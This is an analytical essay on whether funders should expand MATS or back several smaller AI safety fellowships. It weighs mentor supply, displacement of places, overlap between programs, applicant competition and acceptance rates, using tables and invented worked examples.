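# One large AI safety fellowship or many smaller ones

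## What AI safety fellowships do and what the choice is

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a fixed-length program in which they do a research project under an experienced researcher, called the mentor. A typical fellowship lasts two to five months, pays its participants and has them work in one office. The largest is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Smaller ones include LASR Labs and Pivotal in London, ERA in Cambridge and Astra in Berkeley. AI companies now run their own fellowships too.

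MATS says it could not run its upcoming programs without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. A foundation that wants more people trained can pay MATS to grow or pay for separate programs alongside it. Anyone with the skill to run a fellowship faces much the same choice between working for MATS and working for a separate program.

### What a fellowship supplies

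Supervision is the core of an AI safety fellowship. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* program, a mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and answers questions online in between. MATS groups its fellows into streams, each built around the research agenda of one mentor or team, and the streams differ a good deal. In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, fellows attend a session of project pitches, spend about a week trying some of them out, and in the second week start work under the person who pitched the project they were assigned. A biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging.

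Each fellow also has a research manager, a staff member who helps scope the project and get it moving again when it stalls. At MATS, research managers also coach fellows on productivity, job applications and publication. Research managers reduce mentors' workload, which matters because experienced mentors are scarce.

MATS will pay fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $6,400 a month and cover their housing, meals and travel. It will also cover up to $16,000 a month in computing for each fellow on a technical project.

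Fellowships also offer contact with other fellows. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a London organization that grew out of a MATS cohort. In a testimonial for MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them see one another's research before committing to anything. MATS chose the testimonial, but the mechanism is plausible and would work in any program that puts enough people with related interests in one building.

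Many fellows continue the same research after the main program in a funded extension. About 75% of MATS fellows do so, for six to twelve months, and extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time people spend in the program. That implies an average of about thirty weeks of research per place, rather than the twelve weeks of the main program. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months after its nine-week program and accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort. Comparisons of programs by number of places should therefore account for how long each place lasts.

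LASR Labs puts its participants into teams of three or four, unlike programs that give each fellow a separate project. Each team writes one paper with a supervisor. The teams form after an opening week in which participants assess several proposed projects and say which they prefer.

### Why employers use fellowships to judge candidates

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Many of them described organizations that had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire hurt them a lot. The evidence they trusted most, above credentials, interviews and even publications, was having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Letters from university professors counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

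A fellowship produces the kind of evidence these employers want. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described this evidence as a reference from a senior researcher, admission through a demanding selection process, and a paper with the fellow's name on it (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution, podcast interview, January 2026).

MATS has an interest in this account, and Teichman's report synthesizes impressions without counts. Former fellows gave the account some support in a 2025 alumni survey, included in an unsigned analysis of MATS selection data. Asked what had made the program useful to them, they mentioned research skill most often, 32 times. But the three answers about being known and vouched for had 75 mentions in total: 30 for a stronger résumé, 24 for professional connections and 21 for the mentor's reference. The 123 respondents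 chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

The signal has limits. Some of Teichman's interviewees found three months too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A fellowship also helps less with getting jobs that put safety research into products at frontier AI companies, because the companies fill many of these jobs from their own engineering staff.

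A reference helps a fellow get hired only if the employer trusts the person who wrote it. So a new program with little-known mentors could teach as well as MATS and still do less for its fellows' job prospects, at least for the first few years.

### The main programs in late 2026

The programs differ in size, length and subject. MATS announced 120 places for summer 2026, while ERA lists 24 fellows for the same summer, 17 of them in governance or technical governance. The terms for Astra come from *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for applications by Constellation, the Berkeley research center that runs the program. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory by cleverhack, gives ERA's length, the latest LASR stipend and the details for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. SPAR matches mentors with part-time researchers who work from home. Dashes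 in the table mark missing figures.

| Program | Places per cohort | Length | Location | Pay | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 (announced, summer 2026) | 10–12 weeks | Berkeley, London | $6,400 a month plus housing and meals | Technical safety, governance, security, biosecurity, founding organizations |
| Constellation's Astra | – | About 5 months | Berkeley, some in London | $8,400 a month | Technical safety, strategy and governance |
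| Anthropic Fellows | About 32 (inferred) | – | – | – | Safety research with an AI company |
| LASR Labs | 18–24 (inferred) | 13 weeks | London | £15,000 in total | Technical safety |
| Pivotal | About 25 | 9 weeks | London | – | Technical safety and policy |
| ERA | 24 (summer 2026) | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK | Stipend, amount – | Technical safety, governance |
| GovAI | – | One summer | London, Washington | – | Governance |
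| SPAR | – | Part-time | Remote | – | Technical safety and policy |

Two of the sizes are estimates. The range for LASR Labs is based on the six supervisors it named for its winter 2026 round, assuming each led one team of three or four. For Anthropic Fellows, cleverhack repeats a May 2026 estimate that the program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. That gives 32 fellows or slightly more if all the applicants applied to a single cohort.

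On these numbers, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA together have about 70 places a round, well under two-thirds of one MATS cohort. Pivotal lists 129 alumni from seven cohorts, about as many people as MATS now plans to take in one summer.

### How MATS grew

MATS's Summer 2022 cohort, the first at full scale, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. By the start of 2026 the program had 446 alumni and was taking 100 fellows twice a year. In a request for donations, Kidd said MATS wanted to expand the summer and winter cohorts to 120 fellows each, add a third cohort in autumn 2026, and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

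MATS has carried out much of this plan. As part of a move to three fellowships a year, it recruited for its first autumn cohort, a ten-week program scheduled for September 28 to December 4, 2026. *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a MATS job advertisement from September, puts the intake at about 300 fellows a year "and growing". That fits three cohorts of about 100, or two of 120 and a smaller one in autumn.

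It is less clear whether the cohorts have reached 120. *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a mid-2026 version of MATS's home page, listed "over 527" participants since 2021, and by September MATS counted 631. The difference is at most 104, so the summer cohort may have fallen somewhat short of 120, or the earlier total may have already included some of its fellows. MATS gave no size when it opened applications for the winter 2027 cohort, which starts on January 19.

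Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had doubled every year of its history. Its summer cohorts grew by only about 40% a year, from 31 fellows to 120 in four years. Kidd may have been referring to staff, since he was comparing MATS with research teams that were hiring fast. The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, from 7 to a planned 100 over the same four years.

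MATS uses the label "winter 2027" for both the fellowship cohort that starts in January and the first intake of the MATS Residency. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes the residency as a salaried post of 6 to 24 months, paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for up to 30 people annually. Residents pursue their own research agendas and may consult advisors, but no mentor supervises them. MATS wants people with a substantial body of work, including academics moving from neighboring fields and founders of new organizations. It expects to make final offers in late December 2026, so the residency that Kidd proposed is open but has no residents yet. The residency adds no fellowship places, but it gives MATS a presence in Washington, alongside Berkeley and London.

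### Programs run by AI companies

Company-run fellowships have changed the field, which a few years ago could be described as one leading program with some small rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a safety fellowship in collaboration with Constellation. Three of the mentors in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, take part through their employer's program. cleverhack also lists a new Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

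The same companies supply mentors to MATS, where Anthropic researchers have their own stream. An Anthropic researcher who wants to supervise a newcomer may therefore be able to do so through the company's own fellowship, Astra or MATS. A foundation has some influence over Astra and MATS but very little over the company's fellowship. A foundation planning several years ahead has to allow for the possibility that a company will enlarge its fellowship and draw mentors and strong applicants away from every independent program at once, including MATS.

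### Four ways to add places

The simplest way to add places is to expand the flagship fellowship by running larger cohorts or more of them. MATS has been doing both. Its staff already know how to select applicants and manage projects, and employers already know its name.

MATS could also open a branch in another city, keeping its selection process and reputation while being closer to different mentors. It already has a branch in London. Most fellows work in Berkeley, and MATS says those who choose London typically do so to be near their mentor or because they prefer the UK. A branch does not necessarily offer everything the main office does, since non-American fellows can get visa support from MATS for Berkeley but not for London. Washington, where MATS will host residents, would be an obvious candidate for the next branch.

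A separate program can draw on much the same mentors and applicants as MATS. Astra comes close to this. It is in the same city and covers many of the same subjects, and Kidd says former MATS staff helped relaunch it. A funder might still want Astra for its longer format, or as a backup in case MATS runs into trouble.

The last option is a program for a subject, region or group of people that MATS serves poorly. GovAI specializes in governance, and ERA gives most of its places to various kinds of governance. This option overlaps with enlarging MATS, because MATS can add subjects too. In autumn 2026 it opened a biosecurity track and another for people founding organizations. A funder who cares about biosecurity could pay for a new track at MATS instead of a new institution.

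### Additional places and displacement

A funder needs to know how much mentored research each option would add. A place is *additional* if it produces mentored research that would not otherwise have happened in any program. The opposite is *displacement*, in which a new program fills its places with mentors or fellows who would otherwise have joined another program.

A new program can report more places than it adds overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that one opens with 20 fellows and 20 mentors, one for each. Without it, 8 of those mentors would each have supervised a fellow at MATS. The new program reports 20 places, but if MATS cannot replace any of the 8 mentors, only 12 of those places are additional. If MATS replaces all 8, all 20 are additional.

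A new program that draws applicants away from MATS, but not mentors, still adds to the total amount of mentored research. Suppose all 20 of its mentors are new to supervising, but 15 of its fellows turned down MATS to join. MATS fills those 15 places from its waiting list, so the total still rises by 20 projects, and 15 people get into MATS who would otherwise have missed out. The average strength of MATS fellows may fall, by an amount that depends on how good the next people on the list are. The list should be long, since about 2,200 people applied for some 120 offers in summer 2026, according to the analysis of MATS selection data. As long as programs turn away plenty of capable people, the number of additional places depends mostly on the supply of mentors, while competition for applicants mostly affects who fills them.

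The same test applies to growth at the flagship. If MATS adds 20 places by recruiting supervisors who would otherwise have led teams at LASR Labs, it displaces research just as a new rival would. A mentor who takes a fellow in autumn as well as in summer adds a place only if the autumn fellow does not replace one the mentor would have supervised in winter.

Adding places also does not always bring new people into the field, because one person can attend several fellowships. For example, one of the 24 fellows at ERA in summer 2026 had already completed both LASR and MATS. That place may still well have led to research nobody would otherwise have done.

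## Whether a new program brings new mentors

If the number of mentors limits the number of places, a funder needs to know whether a second program can find mentors the first would not have used. People working to grow the AI safety field were already arguing about this in 2022, when MATS had seven mentors.

### The claim that only one program could survive

That year Akash, who writes about how to grow the field, published *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see*, a list of eleven ideas. One was a much bigger version of MATS, and Akash also welcomed programs that would compete with MATS. A commenter objected, citing a conversation with a MATS organizer at a conference in San Francisco. When the commenter asked about starting a competitor at MIT, the organizer reportedly said that only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people could do this kind of mentoring.

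This argument comes from a secondhand report of one conversation, but it is serious. If the same 15 people do all the mentoring, a second program can only take mentors from the first. Funders then pay two sets of staff to support the same number of fellows.

Akash gave four replies:

- MATS used an apprenticeship model, in which each participant had a mentor, and some other ways of training people need fewer mentors. Akash's example was Refine, an incubator for people with research ideas of their own.
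- No single program was likely to reach every possible mentor. Many researchers with a medium amount of experience could already take someone on, much as experienced graduate students supervise undergraduates.
- Programs could appeal to different audiences. Akash mentioned PIBBSS, which recruits from fields such as biology and social science, and a fellowship for philosophers.
- Competition was probably healthy. Akash worried that people saw an existing program and concluded they should stay out of its area.

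The point about medium-experience researchers is the most direct reply to the organizer, because it implies that there are more than 15 available mentors. Reaching a different audience helps only if that audience can learn from different mentors, as philosophers perhaps can. Competition might push programs to treat mentors better, but it would not increase the number of mentors.

Akash also guessed that another program might dominate in five years, or MATS might still dominate but look extremely different. Four years later, MATS still dominates and is much bigger.

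### How many mentors there turned out to be

MATS has published enough figures to test the claim. It described its mentor selection for winter 2024–25 in detail, and its *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* give totals for those cohorts. Kidd supplied the acceptance rates for summer 2022 and winter 2026. The other two rates are the number of mentors divided by the number of applicants.

| Cohort | People who applied to mentor | Mentors | Share accepted | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
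|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 7 | 100% | 31 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 50% | 98 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | 27% | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | – | 100 (planned) | – | 120 (planned) | 1.2 |

As a forecast, 15 mentors was much too low, but comparing it with 100 overstates the error because the average mentor now has far fewer fellows. At the 2022 ratio of fellows to mentors, 15 mentors could have supervised about 66 fellows, and a cohort of 120 would need only 27 mentors.

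Many of the mentors also share projects. In a summer 2026 stream at MATS with researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations, each project had one primary mentor, and some projects also had co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. So 100 listed mentors provide less supervision than 100 people each running a project alone would.

Fellowships add to the pool of mentors after a delay, but the organizer also treated that pool as fixed. Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland went through MATS, then went on to lead research organizations and came back as mentors. Kidd says several mentors, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, credit MATS with helping them learn to lead research. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

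Even in 2022, Kidd did not think MATS was using every good mentor. Kidd's list from that year, *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*, proposed a London copy of MATS that would draw on mentors in and around the city, such as researchers at DeepMind. Kidd wanted the copy to wait until MATS had fixed its early problems and outgrown one location. The list also proposed a similar program for AI governance, and rolling admissions for researchers who need help at irregular times.

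So a good mentor might have stayed out of MATS because of where they lived, when they were free or what they worked on. MATS has since removed some of these obstacles by opening a London office, adding a governance track and running three cohorts a year. A new London program with the same format as MATS will therefore find fewer new mentors than it would have in 2022.

### What a low acceptance rate shows

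MATS now turns away nearly three-quarters of the people who offer to mentor. That rate mostly measures willingness, so the people turned away may not be a large reserve for a new program. Offering to mentor takes little effort, and it can bring a researcher a future employee and months of skilled help that someone else pays for.

The rate also depends on how a program finds its applicants. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that MATS had just held its first open call for mentors. The rate was 100% in 2022, probably because MATS approached the people it wanted. Kidd also estimated that mentor applications were growing by about 50% a year and the field as a whole by about 25%. If both estimates are right, a growing share of the field is applying to mentor, and many of the newer applicants are probably less senior.

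The best evidence about rejected mentor applicants comes from the winter 2024–25 round of MATS. The 87 applicants asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS had 80 places. Twelve advisors from research organizations, AI companies, policy institutes and funders rated the applicants from 1 to 10, with a median of four advisors per applicant. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and took some who averaged 5 to 7 to add variety. It set these cut-offs partly to reach 80 fellows, so with a bigger budget it might have accepted some of the applicants it rejected.

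But MATS then had trouble filling even the 80 places, because some mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them. It offered the spare places to other mentors and went to its waiting list, but still finished with 77 fellows. This suggests that the 223 requests greatly overstated how many more fellows MATS could have placed with mentors it rated highly. It doesn't prove that good mentors had run out, since late changes are hard to organize.

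MATS's acceptance rate for mentors varied a lot by subject. It took 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do. It took only 7 of 24 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A new interpretability program could have approached 17 willing mentors whom MATS did not take in that round alone, and a new oversight and control program could have approached 7. Whether the 17 were good enough is a matter of judgment, and MATS did not publish its ratings.

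The ratings are also a weaker guide to mentoring than to research. MATS could ask research managers and fellows about returning mentors they had worked with, but for first-time mentors it relied on the application and whatever the advisors happened to know. It probably rejected some people who would have mentored well and accepted some who did not. A small program that tries out first-time mentors could therefore add good ones even if MATS had rejected most of them, though its funder should expect more disappointments.

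### Programs that use the same mentors

The clearest case of shared mentors is from 2023, when Constellation opened applications for its first Astra Fellowship. A reader asked how to choose between Astra and MATS, which were running at similar times. One reply pointed out that Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentoring in both. Another, arguing that the programs were distinct, said they shared a few advisors but most were different.

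Both replies matter to a funder. Most of Astra's advisors could have added to the supply of mentors, but the four who overlapped were among the best known in the field, and well-known mentors attract applicants and impress employers. Their Astra places added something only if the four found extra hours instead of dividing the hours they already had. Even the most committed mentors run out of time. Kidd described Hubinger as perhaps MATS's most important source of mentoring for people who start new lines of research, but Hubinger was too busy to mentor in summer 2026.

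MATS had trouble finding governance mentors. Kidd said in 2024 that MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for its summer 2023 program and only one was interested. A second attempt the next winter had little success. For the following two cohorts, MATS wrote to 25 people and seven expressed interest. Kidd thought one reason was that fellowships at RAND, GovAI, ERA, Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy were already making good use of the available people.

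Kidd suggested another reason, which supports having separate programs. Some governance researchers may not want to be publicly associated with MATS because of its links to AI alignment and to the Berkeley community around it. A researcher who advises governments might agree to mentor at a policy institute but not at MATS, even if MATS expanded.

Kidd also said that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors. MATS could then replace some of ERA's places, but only those whose mentors were willing to move. The shortage also eased fairly quickly. In winter 2024–25, 15 governance researchers applied to mentor at MATS, and it accepted six.

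In London, some mentors come from the same pool as MATS mentors and some are new. LASR Labs names nine supervisors from its current and previous cohorts. Most work at organizations that also supply MATS mentors, such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. None of the nine is among the mentors Kidd named on the podcast, but Kidd was naming famous ones. A shared employer is weak evidence that one program takes mentors from another, since a big research organization may have several people able to mentor and only one or two who already do.

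### The shortage of senior supervisors

In John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS, employers described a shortage of senior supervisors, which at first seems inconsistent with 115 people volunteering to mentor. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so an organization that hires too fast can overwhelm the supervisors it has. Some of the larger organizations had room for more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

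Kidd's description of AI companies fits this account. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 direct reports and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Companies with teams that large ask whether a new hire is worth the extra management and could soon manage others.

The interviews are limited because MATS chose the organizations and only a few interviewees worked in governance. The interviewees were also talking about supervising employees, which is a bigger commitment than meeting a fellow for an hour a week over one summer. A researcher may be willing to mentor but unable to run a team. That probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the interviews and the number of volunteers, and differences in seniority probably explain some of the rest.

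Because of the shortage, recruiting a mentor for a fellowship can reduce supervision elsewhere. A senior researcher who spends four hours a week on fellows may have less time to supervise junior colleagues at their own organization. Teichman proposes developing people who can work more independently and later mentor others, so it is useful to ask any program how many of its former fellows become mentors.

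Mentors' reasons to volunteer may also change. Teichman's interviewees expected that within two to five years, AI would reduce demand for junior people who carry out technical work. Mentors who take fellows mainly for help with experiments may then want fewer fellows.

### How programs stretch a mentor's time

Most MATS mentors take one to a few fellows. In winter 2024–25 the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one other the summer before. How much time this takes depends on the mentor. In summer 2026 one stream on the theory of agents offered each fellow an hour alone with the mentor every week, plus a two-hour group meeting, which comes to five hours a week for a mentor with three fellows. Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream had one scheduled group hour a week, with other conversations when fellows needed them.

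Mentors can also bring in colleagues. For an autumn 2026 stream on pandemic modeling, MATS promised a weekly 30- to 60-minute meeting with the mentor and roughly weekly help from a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student in the mentor's group. The junior colleague gets practice in supervising, and the mentor can spend less time supporting each fellow.

LASR Labs saves supervisors' time by putting three or four people on one project. One meeting with the supervisor serves the whole team, and LASR staff provide management and other support. The saving is largest if the aim is to train people. If the aim is to produce research, a team of four should count as one project, although probably a more ambitious one than a single fellow could finish. A supervisor may also find it harder to say what each member contributed, which could weaken the references that employers care about.

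Research managers take over another part of the work, so a mentor can spend the weekly hour on research questions. But they can't replace an expert's judgment about whether an idea is worth pursuing, and their salaries add to the cost of each place.

SPAR recruits less senior mentors, much as Akash proposed. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* asks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Mentors choose how many people to take and commit 2 to 10 hours a week. In autumn 2025 SPAR had 80 projects and 309 participants, or almost four people per project, according to Kairos, which runs it. If a mentor divides the time evenly among that many, each participant gets about half an hour to two and a half hours a week.

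This lower bar let SPAR offer more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Some of the mentors came from MATS. AI Safety Camp, another part-time online program, works similarly. One of its organizers says that a lower bar for project leads allows a much bigger program but means some leads learn the job as they go.

Kidd expects SPAR's participants to have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows, but notes that other differences between the programs could confound the comparison. SPAR, for example, is remote and part-time. Kidd also says several MATS alumni credit SPAR or AI Safety Camp with helping them become research leads. A program with junior mentors may therefore contribute most by giving future senior mentors their first supervising experience.

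### An example in mentor hours

Counting mentors' hours makes it easier to see when a new program adds places for fellows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MATS has ten mentors who each give four hours a week. Each fellow needs two hours a week, one for a meeting and one for reading drafts and answering messages, so MATS can take 20 fellows. Then a new program opens with five mentors who also give four hours a week each.

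| Where the five mentors come from | Total mentor hours a week | Places at MATS | Places at the new program | Total places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new program opens | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| They leave MATS, which finds no replacements | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| They stay at MATS and split their hours equally | 40 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| They have never mentored before | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| They leave MATS, which replaces them with people it had turned away | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

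Recruiting five new mentors adds ten places. Moving the five existing mentors adds none unless MATS can replace them, in which case it also adds ten. The replacements would be people MATS had rated lower or had no room for, so MATS would take the risk on new mentors while the new program got the experienced ones.

A better-designed program can add places without using more of mentors' time. Suppose the five mentors leave MATS and MATS doesn't replace them, but strong research managers at the new program cut the mentor time each fellow needs from two hours to one hour and 20 minutes. Each mentor there can then take three fellows instead of two. The new program has 15 places and MATS has 10, so the total rises from 20 to 25. MATS could get the same gain by hiring more research managers, so the five extra places support hiring research managers more than starting a separate program.

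The example leaves out extensions, in which mentors keep supervising their fellows after the main program. A mentor who takes two fellows in summer may still be supervising both through autumn and winter, and so have no time for anyone new. A program with short extensions or none frees its mentors sooner, but gives each fellow less research time.

### What to ask about a list of mentors

A funder considering a new fellowship should ask for the names of its mentors and speak to several of them without the organizer present. Some questions to put to them:

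- What will you do with these hours if the program does not open? Someone who would mentor at MATS or Astra instead brings few additional places. Someone who would do their own research brings more, at the cost of that research.
- Have you applied to mentor elsewhere, and what happened? A rejection may reflect a low rating, a crowded subject or a shortage of places, and the funder should try to find out which.
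- Why does this program suit you better? A good answer describes an obstacle that the new program removes, such as the city, the dates or an unwillingness to work under the MATS name.
- How many hours a week have you agreed to, for how many fellows, and does that include an extension? Mentors who appear on two programs' lists should give a separate figure for each.
- Who has seen you supervise? Former fellows and research managers can describe what a mentor is like to work with, and a publication record can't. First-time mentors need a more experienced colleague who will check in on them.

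The organizer should also say what happens if mentors drop out or take fewer fellows than planned. MATS could choose from 87 mentor applicants in winter 2024–25 and still missed its target by three fellows. A program with eight mentors and no waiting list could lose a quarter of its places if two mentors get busy.

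## Whether programs compete for the same applicants

The supply of mentors mostly determines how many places exist. Programs compete for strong applicants, since someone with several offers can accept only one. This competition matters to a funder if it leaves places empty, or if the next applicants in line are much weaker than those already admitted.

### People who do more than one fellowship

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* has the most detailed data on movement between programs. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs that seemed likely to lead straight to a job, and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

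| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European AI policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The table leaves out Tarbell, a journalism fellowship, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which have 33 profiles between them. Some percentages represent very few people. ERA's 20.2% is 17 fellows, and PIBBSS's 9.7% is three.

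Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. People often leave junior programs off LinkedIn, so the true share with an earlier fellowship is probably higher. The true share with a later one is probably also higher, because current fellows have had no time to do another. This matters most for MATS, because it has grown quickly and many of its fellows are recent.

Clay also counted how many people had gone directly between each pair of programs, in either direction. MATS had 13 such links with SPAR, 9 with AI Safety Camp and 7 with ARENA, a technical training course. GovAI had 13 with ERA, 9 with IAPS and 7 with Talos. Clay was surprised that the totals matched, because the governance programs are much smaller than MATS. The counts are rough, though. Clay lists nine links between GovAI and IAPS but only four IAPS fellows who had done any other fellowship.

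### A ladder or repeated training

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine programs is meant to be much more senior than the others. If the programs offer similar training, some people are getting it twice while others get none. But fellows may instead be learning the basics in one program before doing harder research in the next.

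MATS and ERA fit the ladder fairly well. MATS fellows were more than twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while ERA fellows were more likely to have done another one after ERA than before it. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time and online, so most people who did MATS and one of these two programs probably did MATS second.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, arranges the programs in a grid by subject and by how ready an applicant should be. Its top level for technical research includes MATS, Astra and Anthropic Fellows, with SPAR, LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal one level down. The author filled in the grid with help from the AI model Claude and accepts that people could dispute the placements. One commenter objected to putting ERA at the same level as SPAR and preferred three tiers: part-time unpaid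 programs, competitive full-time ones and a small elite.

In governance, it is harder to tell which fellowship people did first. Many of the 13 links between ERA and GovAI probably run from ERA to GovAI, since ERA fellows who did another fellowship mostly did it afterwards. But GovAI fellows were nearly as likely to do another fellowship after GovAI as before it.

Most people also skip the lower steps of the ladder, as about seven in eight had no earlier fellowship on their profiles. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether summer 2026 MATS applicants with more kinds of previous involvement in AI safety were more likely to be on a stream's list of preferred applicants. Using the number of kinds to guess which of two applicants was on the list, when only one was, would be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. This is weak evidence against a ladder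 because the measure ignores depth, so a serious research program can count for no more than a short course.

Several readers of Clay's post were less worried about repetition. One reported that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, and compared this to students taking several internships. So people would probably repeat fellowships even if MATS were the only one. Another pointed out that changing careers might take one person three months and another six. A third wondered how many people return mainly for the money. Those people might do just as well with a grant, which would free their mentors to work with someone else.

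Clay's data includes only people who got into a program, so it doesn't measure competition for applicants. Someone who applied to six programs and got into one appears as a person with one fellowship.

### One applicant and seven programs

An applicant writing as yeedrag published a log of applications to seven programs, starting with SPAR's autumn 2025 round, followed by programs for 2026. The seven include the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which takes summer interns, and MARS, a mostly online program that begins with two weeks in Cambridge.

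| Program | Hours spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Work test, no offer |
| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Declined the final interview after the Astra offer |
| Total | 61 | Three offers |

The total is closer to 60 hours if MARS took three hours, as its separate entries suggest. Astra and MATS shared a two-hour coding test, which the table counts only under MATS.

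The longest parts of the applications were each specific to one program. At MATS, yeedrag spent 13 hours on applications to particular streams and four on the general form. Astra required seven hours of work tests and a five-hour exercise in which applicants ran experiments on an assigned topic and prepared a presentation. ERA made an offer after a short form, a recorded interview and a live interview, which took three and a half hours in total.

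Selection also involved some luck. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, and yeedrag got a place after a conversation with Kairos. At MATS, the only work test came from a mentor yeedrag had not applied to.

Yeedrag is just one applicant, and an unusually successful one, but the case shows how programs can compete for the same person. ERA lost a fellow to Astra, and LASR Labs lost a finalist. Yeedrag chose Astra to return to Constellation and work in Berkeley, which the two British programs could not offer. LASR Labs seems to expect this overlap, since it tells people about MATS, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA in its call for applications.

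### Acceptance rates

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. That is 5.7% of applicants, or about 16% of the 804 who reached the last stage, in which streams review applicants themselves. For summer 2025, Kidd gave lower rates of 4.3% for first-stage applicants and about 7% for those who completed every stage. The last-stage rates are hard to compare because in 2026 MATS used a central review to remove most applicants before the streams saw them.

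The same change makes it hard to tell how fast interest is growing. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,454 in summer 2025 to 2,210 a year later. But if 98 fellows were 4.3% of first-stage applicants in 2025, about 2,300 people started an application that summer. The number of interested people may therefore have hardly changed, and more of their applications may count as complete under the new process.

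Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programs accept 1–5%. Yeedrag gives an acceptance rate of about 18% for SPAR's autumn 2025 round and believes ERA makes offers to about 1% of applicants, though these figures are partly hearsay. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because many people apply to several programs. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programs, and each program has 40 places. Every program accepts 4% of its applicants, but 200 of the 1,000 people, or 20%, get a place. Adding up applicants across rounds causes a similar problem. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the program's summer 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort.

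The many unsuccessful applications also take time. With about 25 places and a 3% acceptance rate, Pivotal would have around 830 applicants. Pivotal shortened its main form for 2026, and most people now finish it in under an hour. Each mentor's section takes another 15 to 30 minutes. If the average applicant spends an hour and a half, that comes to about 1,250 hours in total, or 50 hours for each fellow Pivotal accepts. A new program of the same kind would take up a similar amount of applicants' time, most of it from people it turns down.

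### What happens when a fellow chooses a new program

When a new program attracts someone from MATS, the next person on MATS's waiting list may already have a place elsewhere, so the vacancy moves on to another program. Here is an invented example in which a new program opens with 20 places and mentors who have never supervised before:

1. The new program fills its 20 places. Twelve of the fellows turned down MATS to join, and the other eight had no other offer.
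2. MATS invites 12 people from its waiting list. Eight of them had no place anywhere, and four had already accepted one at a smaller program.
3. The smaller program loses those four and invites four people who had no place.

Twenty more people now have a fellowship: eight in the new program, eight at MATS and four in the smaller program. They are the last people these programs admitted, and they may be weaker on average than the new program's fellows. Suppose mentors would rate the new program's fellows 8 out of 10 on average, and the 20 people who would otherwise have missed out 6. The gain is then 20 fellows averaging 6, although the new program can truthfully report 20 fellows averaging 8.

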